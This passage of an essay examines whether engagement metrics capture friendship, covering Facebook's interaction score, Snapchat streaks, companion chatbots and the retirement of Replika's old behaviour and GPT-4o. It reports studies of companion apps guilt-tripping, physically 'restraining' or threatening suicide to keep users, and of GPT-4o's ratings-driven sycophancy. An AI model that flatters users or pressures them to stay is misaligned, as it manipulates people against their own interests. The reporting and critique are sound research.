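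In a third study, with 401 people, Folk and colleagues found that the relative benefits of talking to a chatbot may shrink when its claims about itself are too human-like. PaLM 2's invented memories seem to have had the opposite effect in Freiburg, where participants believed a person had written them. If both findings hold, human-like claims increase closeness when people believe them and can reduce it when people know they come from a machine. A closeness score would then depend partly on how convincing the pretence is.

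## Facebook's meaningful-interactions score and Snapchat's streaks

People on a social platform can care about each other, so if the platform's metrics fail to measure friendship, the reason cannot be that one partner is artificial. Facebook and Snapchat each built a metric that looks closer to friendship than time spent or messages sent. Facebook scored interactions between users and took account of how close they were. Snapchat counted only the days when both people had sent something.

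### Why Facebook changed its feed

In January 2018, Facebook announced a new aim for the algorithm that orders its News Feed, the scrolling list of posts users see when they open the site. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), who ran the News Feed, explained that Facebook would predict which posts users might want to discuss with their friends, such as a friend's request for advice, and show those posts higher. It would also prioritize posts from friends and family over public content. Mosseri added that goading people into commenting was not meaningful interaction and that Facebook would keep demoting posts that did it.

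A month earlier, Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2017) had said that people's health and happiness depend heavily on the strength of their relationships. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice and told users he expected them to spend less time on the site. Fortune (2018) reported soon afterwards that time on Facebook had fallen by roughly 5%.

The company also had a less publicised motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) described internal documents that the Wall Street Journal had reviewed. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and for years users had been posting less about their own lives. Employees feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. More interaction between users would serve both motives, so at first the company did not have to choose between them.

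### How the score worked

Facebook named its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. An internal note from December 2017 gave the weights for the first half of 2018, and Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reported them for CNN in 2021:

- A like earned 1 point.
- A reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry", earned 5 points, and so did a reshare without any added text.
- A reply to an event invitation earned 15 points.
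- A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30 points. To be significant it needed at least five different tokens (roughly, words), although a photo or video was enough in a message or reshare.

Facebook could then adjust the total with a multiplier based on how close the two people were. The multiplier was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Metz gives no figure for friends.

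Hagey and Horwitz report the same point values as Metz for likes, reactions, reshares without added text and significant comments, but they report 30 points for an event reply where Metz reports 15. Metz's figure is probably the better one for early 2018, because she took it from the note that set the launch weights.

The score measured Facebook's success and also guided the ranking of posts. Arvind Narayanan explains in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that platforms rank posts largely by predicted engagement because they can record clicks and comments immediately, but cannot observe, when choosing the next post, whether it will make someone happier next year. In simplified form, Facebook's system estimated how likely a user was to take each action and weighted the estimates. With these weights, a 10% chance of a significant comment adds 3 points, compared with 1 point for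 a certain like.

Facebook's staff had just over a month to choose the weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts people would write. A comment's weight therefore depended partly on how well comments kept people posting. This mattered to Facebook because it was worried about declining posts, but it does not show whether the commenter cares.

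The survey respondents found more meaning in whom they interacted with than in the type of interaction. Yet Facebook's score assigned from 1 to 30 points depending on the type, while the lowest reported multiplier for the users' relationship was 0.3. If interactions between friends kept their full value, a friend's comment was worth only about three times as much as a stranger's.

Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out to Metz that the note did not mention asking users about the content of posts or comments. Content seems to matter a great deal. In *What Are Meaningful Social Interactions in Today's Media Landscape?*, Litt, Zhao and colleagues asked more than 4,600 people in the United States, India and Japan to describe a recent interaction. The meaningful ones had an emotional, informational or practical effect on people's lives. A five-word minimum doesn't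 test for any of these effects.

### A friend's news and a quarrel

Suppose a woman tells her friends that her father has recovered from an operation. Forty friends like the post, six add a heart and four write a few kind sentences. Meanwhile, a page posts an insulting generalisation about a group of people, and sixty strangers argue about it in the comments. The table uses an assumed multiplier of 1 for friends.

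| Interaction | Points each | Friend's news | Provocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 40 likes: 40 | 10 likes: 10 |
| Reactions | 5 | 6 hearts: 30 | 30 angry faces: 150 |
| Reshares without text | 5 | None: 0 | 20 reshares: 100 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 4 comments: 120 | 60 comments: 1,800 |
| Total before multiplier | | 190 | 2,060 |
| Multiplier | | 1 | 0.3 |
| Score | | 190 | 618 |

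The provocation ranks higher, with more than three times the score even after the discount for strangers. Thirteen hostile comments would have put it ahead. Facebook's separate preference for posts from friends could reverse the order, but only by more than tripling the friend's score. The real system also predicted interactions for each user and used many other signals, so these totals only illustrate how the weights combine.

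If the people quarrelling are friends, the provocation keeps all 2,060 points, because the formula's multiplier for closeness is the same whether they are comforting or insulting each other.

### What Facebook's researchers found

The change worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 indicated that it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, which supports the part of the change that favoured friends and family.

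When Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many felt that the quality of their feeds had fallen, as Goodhart's law would predict. But the surveys were about feeds, and people can dislike their feeds while their friendships remain as good as before.

Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, also complained to Facebook in autumn 2018. He wrote that a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of had drawn 16,000 comments and 13,000 shares, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its posts about self-care and animals did poorly. Peretti had an interest in the matter because BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic. But a Facebook researcher who looked into it found that negative comments on posts linking to BuzzFeed led to more clicks, and saw a similar problem when examining 13 other publishers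 and domains.

Political parties also adapted. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had shifted from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that the team blamed the new algorithm. The figure is the team's own estimate, and politicians have a reason to blame others for their negative campaigning. Still, their account fits the data scientists' finding that reshares contained a disproportionate amount of misinformation and "toxicity".

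Most of this evidence concerns publishers and politics, but an employee's presentation from May 2018 deals more directly with friendship. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin quote it in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. The presentation argues that a ranked feed leaves almost no downside to adding a friend, because users rarely see posts from people who don't interest them. Adding someone then means "I might conceivably care about something you share someday" rather than "I care about you."

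This was one employee's argument about ranking in general, and colleagues disagreed with it in the comments. If it is right and people add friends without caring about them, a multiplier based on who is friends with whom is a poor guide to how much they care, even though that part of the score was supposed to represent relationships.

### What the company changed and how it defended itself

Facebook's data scientists traced part of the problem to "downstream MSI", which raised a post's rank if the algorithm predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Facebook removed this factor from its ranking of civic and health content in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, proposed removing it more widely. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch the change if there was "a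 material tradeoff with MSI impact".

Facebook had introduced MSI as a proxy for good interactions, but it was now deciding whether to fix MSI based on how the fix would affect MSI itself. In an undated plan for countries at risk of unrest, Facebook staff listed MSI among the "core growth metrics" they would monitor.

At launch, the angry reaction earned the same 5 points as "love", although one employee had asked beforehand whether this would favour controversial posts. Facebook later reduced it to 1.5 points, and in September 2020 told employees that it would soon count for nothing. Staff had consulted the communications department about whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. The company also planned to stop counting deleted comments and single-character comments.

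In the invented example, removing the angry reactions lowers the provocation's score only from 618 to 573, because most of its points come from comments. Other reactions can be hostile too: an employee noted in December 2019 that people in Myanmar took "haha" as an insult on posts not meant to be funny. At launch, a "haha" would have earned a post 5 points, before any adjustment for closeness, whether it came from a friend laughing at a joke or an enemy laughing at bad news.

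In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to limit the damage.

Facebook defended the original change in public and to its staff. A spokeswoman told Metz that it wasn't a "sea change", since the ranking already used likes, comments and shares, and that significant research had led to it. Facebook argued in *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to employees in autumn 2021, that polarisation in the United States began decades before social media and had fallen in several countries where many people use social media. Private messaging apps, which don't rank posts, also carry misinformation.

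These are reasonable grounds for doubting that a ranking change divided whole societies, but they don't answer the narrower objection that the score couldn't distinguish a supportive conversation from a quarrel. The same memo concedes that everyone has a "rogue uncle" with extreme views and that the change made users more likely to see his posts. Because the uncle is family, a score that favours close relationships will tend to promote his posts too.

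### Snapchat's streaks

On Snapchat, a messaging app popular with teenagers, people send each other photos and short videos, or "snaps". According to Business Insider, the app counts how many days in a row two friends have sent each other snaps and shows this streak beside the friend's name with a fire emoji. An hourglass appears when the streak is about to end.

A Snapchat streak requires both people to take part, so someone who writes every day to a person who never replies cannot build one. On Facebook, a single angry stranger can add points to a post without anyone else taking part.

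Snapchat counts a picture of anything toward a streak. In YourTeenMag's *What's a Snapchat Streak?*, Sean Kelly recalls a 900-day streak that began with funny snaps and became "almost a burden". He would photograph the floor at work and send it without a message. In Mic's *17 teens take us inside the world of Snapchat streaks*, teenagers describe people who wake up a few minutes early for school to send everyone a blank screen with the word "streaks" on it.

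One person can keep a streak going by using both accounts. When a Michigan girl's parents took away her phone, she gave her password to a friend in California, fifteen-year-old Abby Rogers. Every day for two weeks, Rogers logged in to both accounts and sent pictures back and forth between them. This was kind, and good evidence that Rogers cared about her friend, but the streak didn't show that, because anyone with both passwords could have produced the same number.

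Many users nevertheless value streaks as a sign of commitment. One fifteen-year-old told Mic that they are "sort of proof of commitment to someone", and another called them a good way to measure a friendship. Teenagers still see streaks this way. McAllister (2026), writing in a school publication, describes the anxiety a streak can cause once its fire emoji has become a symbol of friendship.

These users have a point, since remembering somebody every day takes effort, and people usually make more effort for those they care about. Two friends may also enjoy having a small daily ritual. In *Snapchat streaks*, Van Essen and Van Ouytsel (2023) suggest that the feature can help young people build friendships, although they designed their study to examine its links with fear of missing out and problematic phone use.

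A streak is weaker evidence of commitment when a user sends the same blank picture to a whole list of people, because each streak then takes almost no effort. It is also hard to interpret when users are afraid to stop. One teenager told Mic that friends "get freaked out" if a streak lapses, "so I just do". The teenager may care about the friends' feelings or may want to avoid an argument. Once both people treat the number as proof that they care, each has a reason to keep the streak going even if they have stopped caring.

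The interviews show that people can keep up a long streak while saying little to each other, but not how common this is, since magazines tend to choose striking stories. Streaks can also miss close friendships, because two close friends who telephone every Sunday and never use Snapchat have no streak.

Requiring both people to act does not ensure that either of them cares. In the friendship-nomination study, researchers asked each student how they regarded the other, whereas a streak records only that each account sent a picture. People can send one out of affection, habit, boredom or fear of giving offence. Snapchat could require more, such as a written message every day, but users could send it for any of the same reasons. Counting Facebook comments has the same weakness, since two people who loathe each other can exchange many replies.

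### Friends' posts in 2025 and 2026

Since then, posts from friends have become a small part of what people see on Facebook. In November 2025 the American judge James Boasberg ruled on the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust claim that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had monopolised a market for "personal social networking". Tech Policy Press reported that he was not convinced such a market existed apart from TikTok and YouTube.

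According to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily, the judge in the FTC's case against Meta found that Americans spend only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, viewing content from friends. Short videos recommended by an algorithm take up most of the rest. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC’s Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* reports that the court considered the move towards strangers' videos a response to consumers' preferences rather than a decline in quality.

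That finding was about competition. Users may choose a stranger's video over a friend's post every time and still end up knowing less about their friends. In an email published by Internal Tech Emails, Zuckerberg wrote that such videos would bring up more interesting content but reduce the sense of "feeling connected to the person creating the content".

Outside researchers have had little chance to measure such effects. News visibility is far easier to measure than friendship, yet according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), researchers know relatively little about how Facebook's many ranking changes affected it.

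The trial also revealed an experiment described in a 2021 presentation that Meta had kept largely confidential. Feiner, a journalist who covered the trial, reported that users in the experiment shared more original posts but spent less time on the app, opened it less often and had a lower MSI score. Facebook had introduced the score partly to encourage original posts, yet the score fell when they increased. The drop could still reflect a real loss if the extra posts crowded out something users cared about more, such as a message from a support group, but the score alone does not show whether that happened.

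## Companion apps that try to stop a user saying goodbye

Some teenagers keep up a Snapchat streak because they are afraid of upsetting a friend, and users of AI companion apps can feel a similar pressure when they want to end a conversation. Many say goodbye before they close the app, which signals that they are about to leave. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School points out in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that a company whose app makes money from engagement will be tempted to delay the user at that moment.

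In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked how often people say goodbye to chatbots by searching real conversation logs for 60 common farewells, including abbreviations such as "gtg" and "ttyl". A farewell appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion. The rate rose with the number of messages and exceeded half in some of the longest conversations, so the most involved users are the most likely to say they are leaving.

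### How the apps replied

The researchers then tested Flourish and five other popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI and Chai. In this part of the study, GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, played the users, so only the apps and their replies were real, although the paper's abstract describes "1,200 real farewells". GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with each companion. The researchers then sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the next reply. They started a new account or a fresh conversation each time so that nothing carried over, and collected 200 replies per app.

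Two coders sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The percentages below are shares of those replies and add up to more than 100 because some replies used more than one tactic.

- Premature exit (34%) suggests that the user is leaving too soon.
- Emotional neglect (21%) implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot.
- Pressure to respond (20%) confronts the user with questions, such as why they are going.
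- Fear of missing out (16%) hints at something the user will miss, such as a selfie the chatbot claims to have taken.
- Restraint (13%) describes the chatbot holding the user back, for example by grabbing an arm.
- Ignoring the goodbye (3%) means carrying on as if the user had not sent it.

The coders found at least one tactic in 37.4% of replies from the five apps other than Flourish (374 of 1,000). The abstract gives 43%, which does not match the paper's counts. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, which belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time, produced no manipulative replies.

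These replies differ greatly in severity. A pleasant host might say "You're leaving already?" at the door. Restraint, which a guest would not want from a host, appeared in about 5% of the five apps' replies.

### Why people stayed

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,161 adults to chat for fifteen minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each participant then had to say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics, using wording from the audit. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange of this kind and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

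| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100, later experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

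All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral farewell. The paper's headline increase of up to 14 times is in the number of messages sent after the fear-of-missing-out reply, and even then people stayed for only about a minute and a half. The comparison also somewhat favours the tactics, because the neutral farewell wished the user a peaceful day and closed the conversation, while the other replies invited an answer. A friendly question about the user's plans for tomorrow might also have kept people a little longer.

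Participants then rated how angry, curious and guilty they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, and how enjoyable continuing the chat had seemed. The researchers tested whether each tactic changed these ratings and whether the ratings predicted longer engagement. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the increase in engagement under any tactic. Curiosity explained part of it after the fear-of-missing-out reply, which promised "one more thing". Anger explained part of the increase in messages and words under every tactic but none of the extra time, as one would expect if people wrote a quick protest and left.

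A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the fear-of-missing-out reply with a neutral one after either five or fifteen minutes of chat. The fear-of-missing-out reply worked equally well after either length of chat. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment was about 57 with either reply.

The enjoyment questions measured whether people expected continuing to be fun, so they do not show whether people enjoyed the extra minutes. Curiosity accounted for only six or seven seconds of the extra time in the second experiment, whereas the same reply had added about 82 seconds in the first. Much of the effect probably has a cause that these ratings did not measure.

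Politeness is a plausible explanation for why participants kept writing after one of the tactics. The researchers read 250 conversations in which this happened. People repeated that they were leaving in 75% of them and answered politely in 43%. One participant reassured Jessie with "You take care of yourself too". Another, after the reply about grabbing an arm, offered to come back that evening. None of the four rating scales measured politeness.

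The extra minutes are therefore poor evidence that people enjoyed talking to the companion more. Someone who writes "You can't stop me" adds a message to the session, just as someone having a good time does. Even a curious user may want the next message without liking it.

The fear-of-missing-out reply kept people longest and did not increase their intention to stop using the app, whereas restraint and emotional neglect increased it sharply. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that tactics people don't notice are particularly pernicious. People did notice something about the fear-of-missing-out reply, since readers in the later experiment rated it as more manipulative than the neutral one.

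### Ending the relationship

Participants in these experiments had known Jessie for at most 15 minutes. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries whose romantic relationships with AI companions had lasted between one month and two years. They recruited participants through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and by writing to people who had posted about their experiences. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chat histories.

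Six of the relationships had ended, and some participants had found leaving difficult. One woman decided to delete Replika after her exams, but her companion's emotional farewell made her wonder whether she should. When she logged in again years later for the study, it greeted her by saying it had missed her. A Kindroid user decided to leave but went back because the characters' moving faces seemed so lifelike.

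The most serious case involved a Character.AI companion that another user had modelled on a mentally ill character in a book. The participant didn't know the book, and at first the companion behaved like a gentleman. It later became possessive, and when she tried to break up, it threatened suicide. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat frightened her enough to put her off trying another AI relationship.

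Some companions also made users work to keep the relationship going. One woman said her companion on the app BIMOBIMO blocked her when they argued, and winning him back used up her free messages for the day, so she had to pay for more. The quarrel would have raised both her measured engagement and the company's revenue.

Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and maintain relationships so that users act in the product's interests instead of their own. They conclude that companions are designed to hold on to their users. But they studied what the companions wrote, not the companies' instructions or training, so they can describe the effect more confidently than what the companies intended. The study also cannot show how common such behaviour is, because it relied on 16 volunteers who chose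 which messages to share.

Users can find it hard to leave a companion even when it doesn't try to stop them. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) point out that these relationships have no natural endpoint, because the software can persist indefinitely. They quote a Replika user who worried about what would become of his companion if he could no longer talk to her. Such guilt about leaving differs from the grief users feel when a company withdraws a companion. Knox and colleagues suggest giving the companion a happy ending, as in some versions of the 1990s virtual pet Tamagotchi, where a well-raised pet finds a partner and moves away.

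### How clinging can arise without anyone intending it

A chatbot may try to stop users from leaving because its developer instructed it to keep them talking, but the behavior can also emerge from a training method that never mentions goodbyes. Chai's early reward model, which Irvine and colleagues trained to choose among candidate replies, shows how this can happen.

Suppose a user writes that she is going to bed. If the chatbot wishes her good night, she will probably leave, and Chai's rule would label that reply as not engaging because it was the last in the conversation. If the chatbot says that it has a secret to tell her and she asks what it is, the reply counts as engaging. After training on many such examples, the reward model may well score the secret above the good night when someone else says goodbye, even if nobody at the company wrote that line or knows about it.

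Irvine and colleagues got better results when they counted a reply as engaging only if the user sent at least two more messages. In the Harvard experiment, users sent an average of 3.6 messages after the fear-of-missing-out reply, so it would often have passed this stricter test too.

Selecting for longer conversations is different from selecting for users who come back. In a thirty-day test at Chai, a reward model that predicted whether the user would write again lengthened conversations by 23.6% and raised retention by 12.1%. Another, which predicted whether the user would accept a reply without asking for a new one, lengthened conversations by only 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%. A company that selects for retention therefore has some reason to avoid replies that annoy people. Judging by what people said about leaving the app, it would tend to drop replies that threaten or sound needy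 but keep those that promise one more thing.

The audit only partly fits that prediction. Emotional neglect was more common than fear of missing out, although it kept people for less time and made them much more inclined to leave the app. Chai, the only company in the audit with a published method of this kind, had the lowest rate among the five apps that used the tactics. This is evidence against selection as the main cause, but it is weak because the method dates from 2023 and Chai may have changed it since.

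Another possible explanation is that the chatbots are imitating the human writing they learned from, in which lovers often beg each other to stay. Irvine and colleagues tuned their chatbot on novels because ordinary conversation data made it bland. Several of the apps also let users create characters, and a chatbot playing a jealous lover will write what a jealous lover would say. The suicide threat fits this explanation well, since the character came from a book. In the audit the tactics appeared after only four exchanges, so they do not require a long relationship.

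Both explanations can be true: models can learn clinging replies from human writing, and selection can then make them more frequent. Imitation probably better explains the most dramatic examples. Chai's experiments show that selection can lengthen conversations, but nobody has shown that it produced the farewells in the audit. Flourish also runs on a language model and has a clean record, so learning from human text does not make clinging inevitable. But Flourish differs from the other apps in purpose, business model and design, so we can't tell which difference explains its record. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from optimisation, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning, and whether designers know how common it is. Researchers could test selection directly by comparing the same characters' farewells before and after training for engagement.

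### A friend who asks someone to stay

Friends also do some of these things when someone is leaving. A host may say "Already?" when a guest picks up her coat, ask where she has to be, and remember one last story. Coders using the Harvard categories might count these as three tactics, but most guests would be pleased that the host enjoyed their company.

One difference is that the host will miss his guest, so when he pleads with her to stay, she learns something true about how he regards her. When a chatbot with no feelings claims to need the user, the claim is false, and a user who stays to comfort it helps nobody. Defenders of AI friendship who don't think friendship requires feelings would not accept this difference as decisive.

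A friend who really dreads being alone can still manipulate people into staying. After the first experiment, some participants wrote on Reddit that Jessie reminded them of needy former friends, and one compared it to an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide, though the friends and the ex-girlfriend may have been sincere.

A better test is what happens when staying would be bad for the other person. If the guest says she has an exam in the morning, a good host fetches her umbrella, because he cares about her exam as well as his own evening. He would also be sorry to learn that she had stayed an hour only out of politeness, since he wanted her to want to be there. When a system selects replies to get more messages, an hour she stays out of politeness counts as much as an hour she enjoys, and her exam affects the selection only if it affects whether she keeps writing.

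Defenders and critics of AI friendship could both use this test, because it doesn't depend on whether chatbots have feelings. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions let users end the relationship gracefully, and that they match the user's level of intimacy instead of always trying to increase it. They call this matching "reciprocity", but a chatbot could do it without caring about anyone. Likewise, letting users leave without pressure is good for them whether or not the app is their friend.

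## What users' grief at losing Replika and GPT-4o shows

Companies sometimes end users' relationships with chatbots, and the users have no say. In 2023 the maker of Replika changed how its companions behaved, and in 2025 and 2026 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which some users loved. Many affected users described the loss as a death. Their grief shows how much the chatbots mattered to them, and some people take it as a sign that the friendship was real.

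### Replika in February 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that the app gave minors access to sexually inappropriate content. Replika's parent company, Luka, tightened its age checks. It also removed the paid erotic role-play feature for users everywhere, without telling them. Companions that had joined in sexual conversations now replied "let's change the subject". De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that users wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and that moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before February restore their original companion.

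The researchers collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023 and used software to classify their tone. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141 a day after the change. But people were also posting four times as much, so the share of negative posts is a fairer measure. That share rose from roughly a quarter to somewhat over a third, with no similar rise in the same weeks of 2022.

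Posts with phrases suggesting poor mental health, such as "I want to die", rose from 4 to 63, still under 1% of all posts. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labelled sad and found that 40 of the writers were sad because they felt they had lost their Replika altogether. The forums therefore included both grieving users and dissatisfied customers, and some people were probably both.

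A survey suggests that the mourning was more than annoyance at a worse product. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things for good. On a 100-point scale, they expected to mourn their Replika (64) more than a favourite app, car, game character, voice assistant or brand, but less than a pet (75). They expected to be about as disappointed at losing the app or the car as at losing Replika, though. These were predictions by committed users, almost half of whom saw their Replika as a partner.

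In two experiments, the researchers asked users of various companion apps (320 in the first, 302 in the second) to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn.

| Experiment | Imagined update | Average mourning (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| First | No change in behaviour | 8 |
| First | No change, with an option to go back | 16 |
| First | Companion turns cold | 51 |
| First | Companion turns cold, with an option to go back | 39 |
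| Second | No change in behaviour | 14 |
| Second | Companion understands language better | 21 |
| Second | Companion can talk to thousands more users and love many of them | 40 |

In the last scenario, the companion talked to more than 8,000 other people and was deeply in love with over 600 of them. Participants agreed that this version was technically more capable, but they mourned the old one. Commercial chatbots already talk to many people at once, so the scenario mainly took away the belief that the companion loved only them. Losing that belief can hurt even if it was never true. The participants' grief fits Prvulovich's suggestion that people value a friend for having singled them out.

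Replika users' reports of rejection in 2023 also show how feelings can mislead. Users felt that their companions had turned them down, but the company had changed the software under pressure from a regulator.

### GPT-4o, from flattery to retirement

OpenAI added GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, to ChatGPT in May 2024. An update released on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model markedly sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

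OpenAI's explanation concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, the developer's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI combines several scores, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so adding them had probably made the sycophancy worse.

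Before the release, a small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's release process included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' approval and later called this "the wrong call". The episode looks like a clear case of Goodhart's law, although OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a test that isolates the effect of the ratings.

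In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Like XiaoIce's long-run averages, that measure can still fail to detect flattery, because a person can be satisfied with a flatterer for a long time.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had cried all morning over a model that had felt "like a friend of my heart". Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within five days, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026).

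*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #Keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Many users also objected to losing their choice of model. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to". The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people writing for a public campaign may exaggerate their grief. A later, much larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), found slightly more posts about trust in OpenAI and its response than about experiences with the model.

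On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said newer models now offered more of the warmth users had missed, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Clubic estimated that this could be 800,000 people. The percentage does not measure how much each of them would lose.

More than 21,000 people signed a petition against GPT-4o's retirement. In *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o and Users Are Mourning Its 'Death'*, Small (2026) mentions a woman who wept over the "death" of Barry, her AI husband, and several wrongful-death lawsuits that refer to the model. Some users in China, who need a virtual private network to reach ChatGPT, wrote to OpenAI's investors, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*.

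The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that the campaign was still going in October 2026. One supporter had just proposed that OpenAI release GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that people could run it themselves. OpenAI had kept GPT-4o available to software developers, but was due to switch off the model's oldest version on 23 October.

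The April update lasted only a few days and was not what grieving GPT-4o users were mourning. But OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings in training more generally, so users may have become attached to a warmth that their own approval had helped produce. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

### The hyper-attachment argument

In his 2026 paper on attachment, De Freitas treats reactions like these as distress at separation, one of the four attachment markers. He cites later work by his group that compared the Replika change with the switch to GPT-5. Both changes led to a backlash, but Replika users expressed more sadness and were more likely to describe a total loss. Among users of both products, those who wrote about the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to want it back.

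He then argues that AI companions are "hyper attachment objects", which produce unusually strong attachment because they combine features that other objects of attachment have only in part. A pet is usually available and doesn't judge, but it can't put its owner's feelings into words. A human friend can, but is sometimes unavailable or disapproving. A companion app is always available, responds to the user individually, seems to understand and reliably expresses approval.

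Companions can also appeal to a person's wish to give care. Attachment theory treats caregiving as a separate system, which responds when someone else seems distressed or vulnerable. Unlike a celebrity with a fan, a companion can ask its user for comfort, for example by saying that it will be lonely. De Freitas thinks that leaving then hurts users in two ways, because they lose a source of comfort and also seem to abandon someone in need. He suggests that adolescents may be especially vulnerable, as may older people who have lost family or pets.

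The evidence for this last part is still thin. De Freitas relies on the audit of farewells, but guilt did not explain why people stayed longer with Jessie. He predicts that appeals for care will work better on people who are already attached, and that feeling responsible for a companion will lead people to withdraw from others, even after researchers control for their need for comfort. Researchers could test both predictions, and a negative result would count against the account.

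Khan and Blagrove would want stronger evidence of attachment than posts and questionnaires. But even if De Freitas is right, his theory describes how companions appear to users and leaves open whether the companions care about them.

### An infant's blanket

An infant can show all four markers of attachment towards a blanket. She drags it from room to room, cries when it is in the wash, clutches it when she is frightened, and may explore a strange house more boldly when she has it. We can establish all of this by observing only the infant, so it isn't evidence that the blanket is fond of her.

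Adults form such bonds too. After Sony stopped repairing its Aibo robot dogs in 2014, owners held funerals for them. *Abrupt Termination*, by inbetweenminds, takes this example from the technology ethicist Casey Fiesler.

The same is true when the other party is a person. If the wife of Kagan's deceived businessman had died before him, he would have grieved as deeply as a man whose wife had loved him. His grief would have been sincere and revealed a great deal about him, but it would not have been evidence of how she felt.

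Grief also depends on what the mourner believes was lost. Lai describes research by Banks on Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Some users thought they could move their companion and tried to "reincarnate" it on another service. Others believed it could exist only in that app and mourned an irrevocable death.

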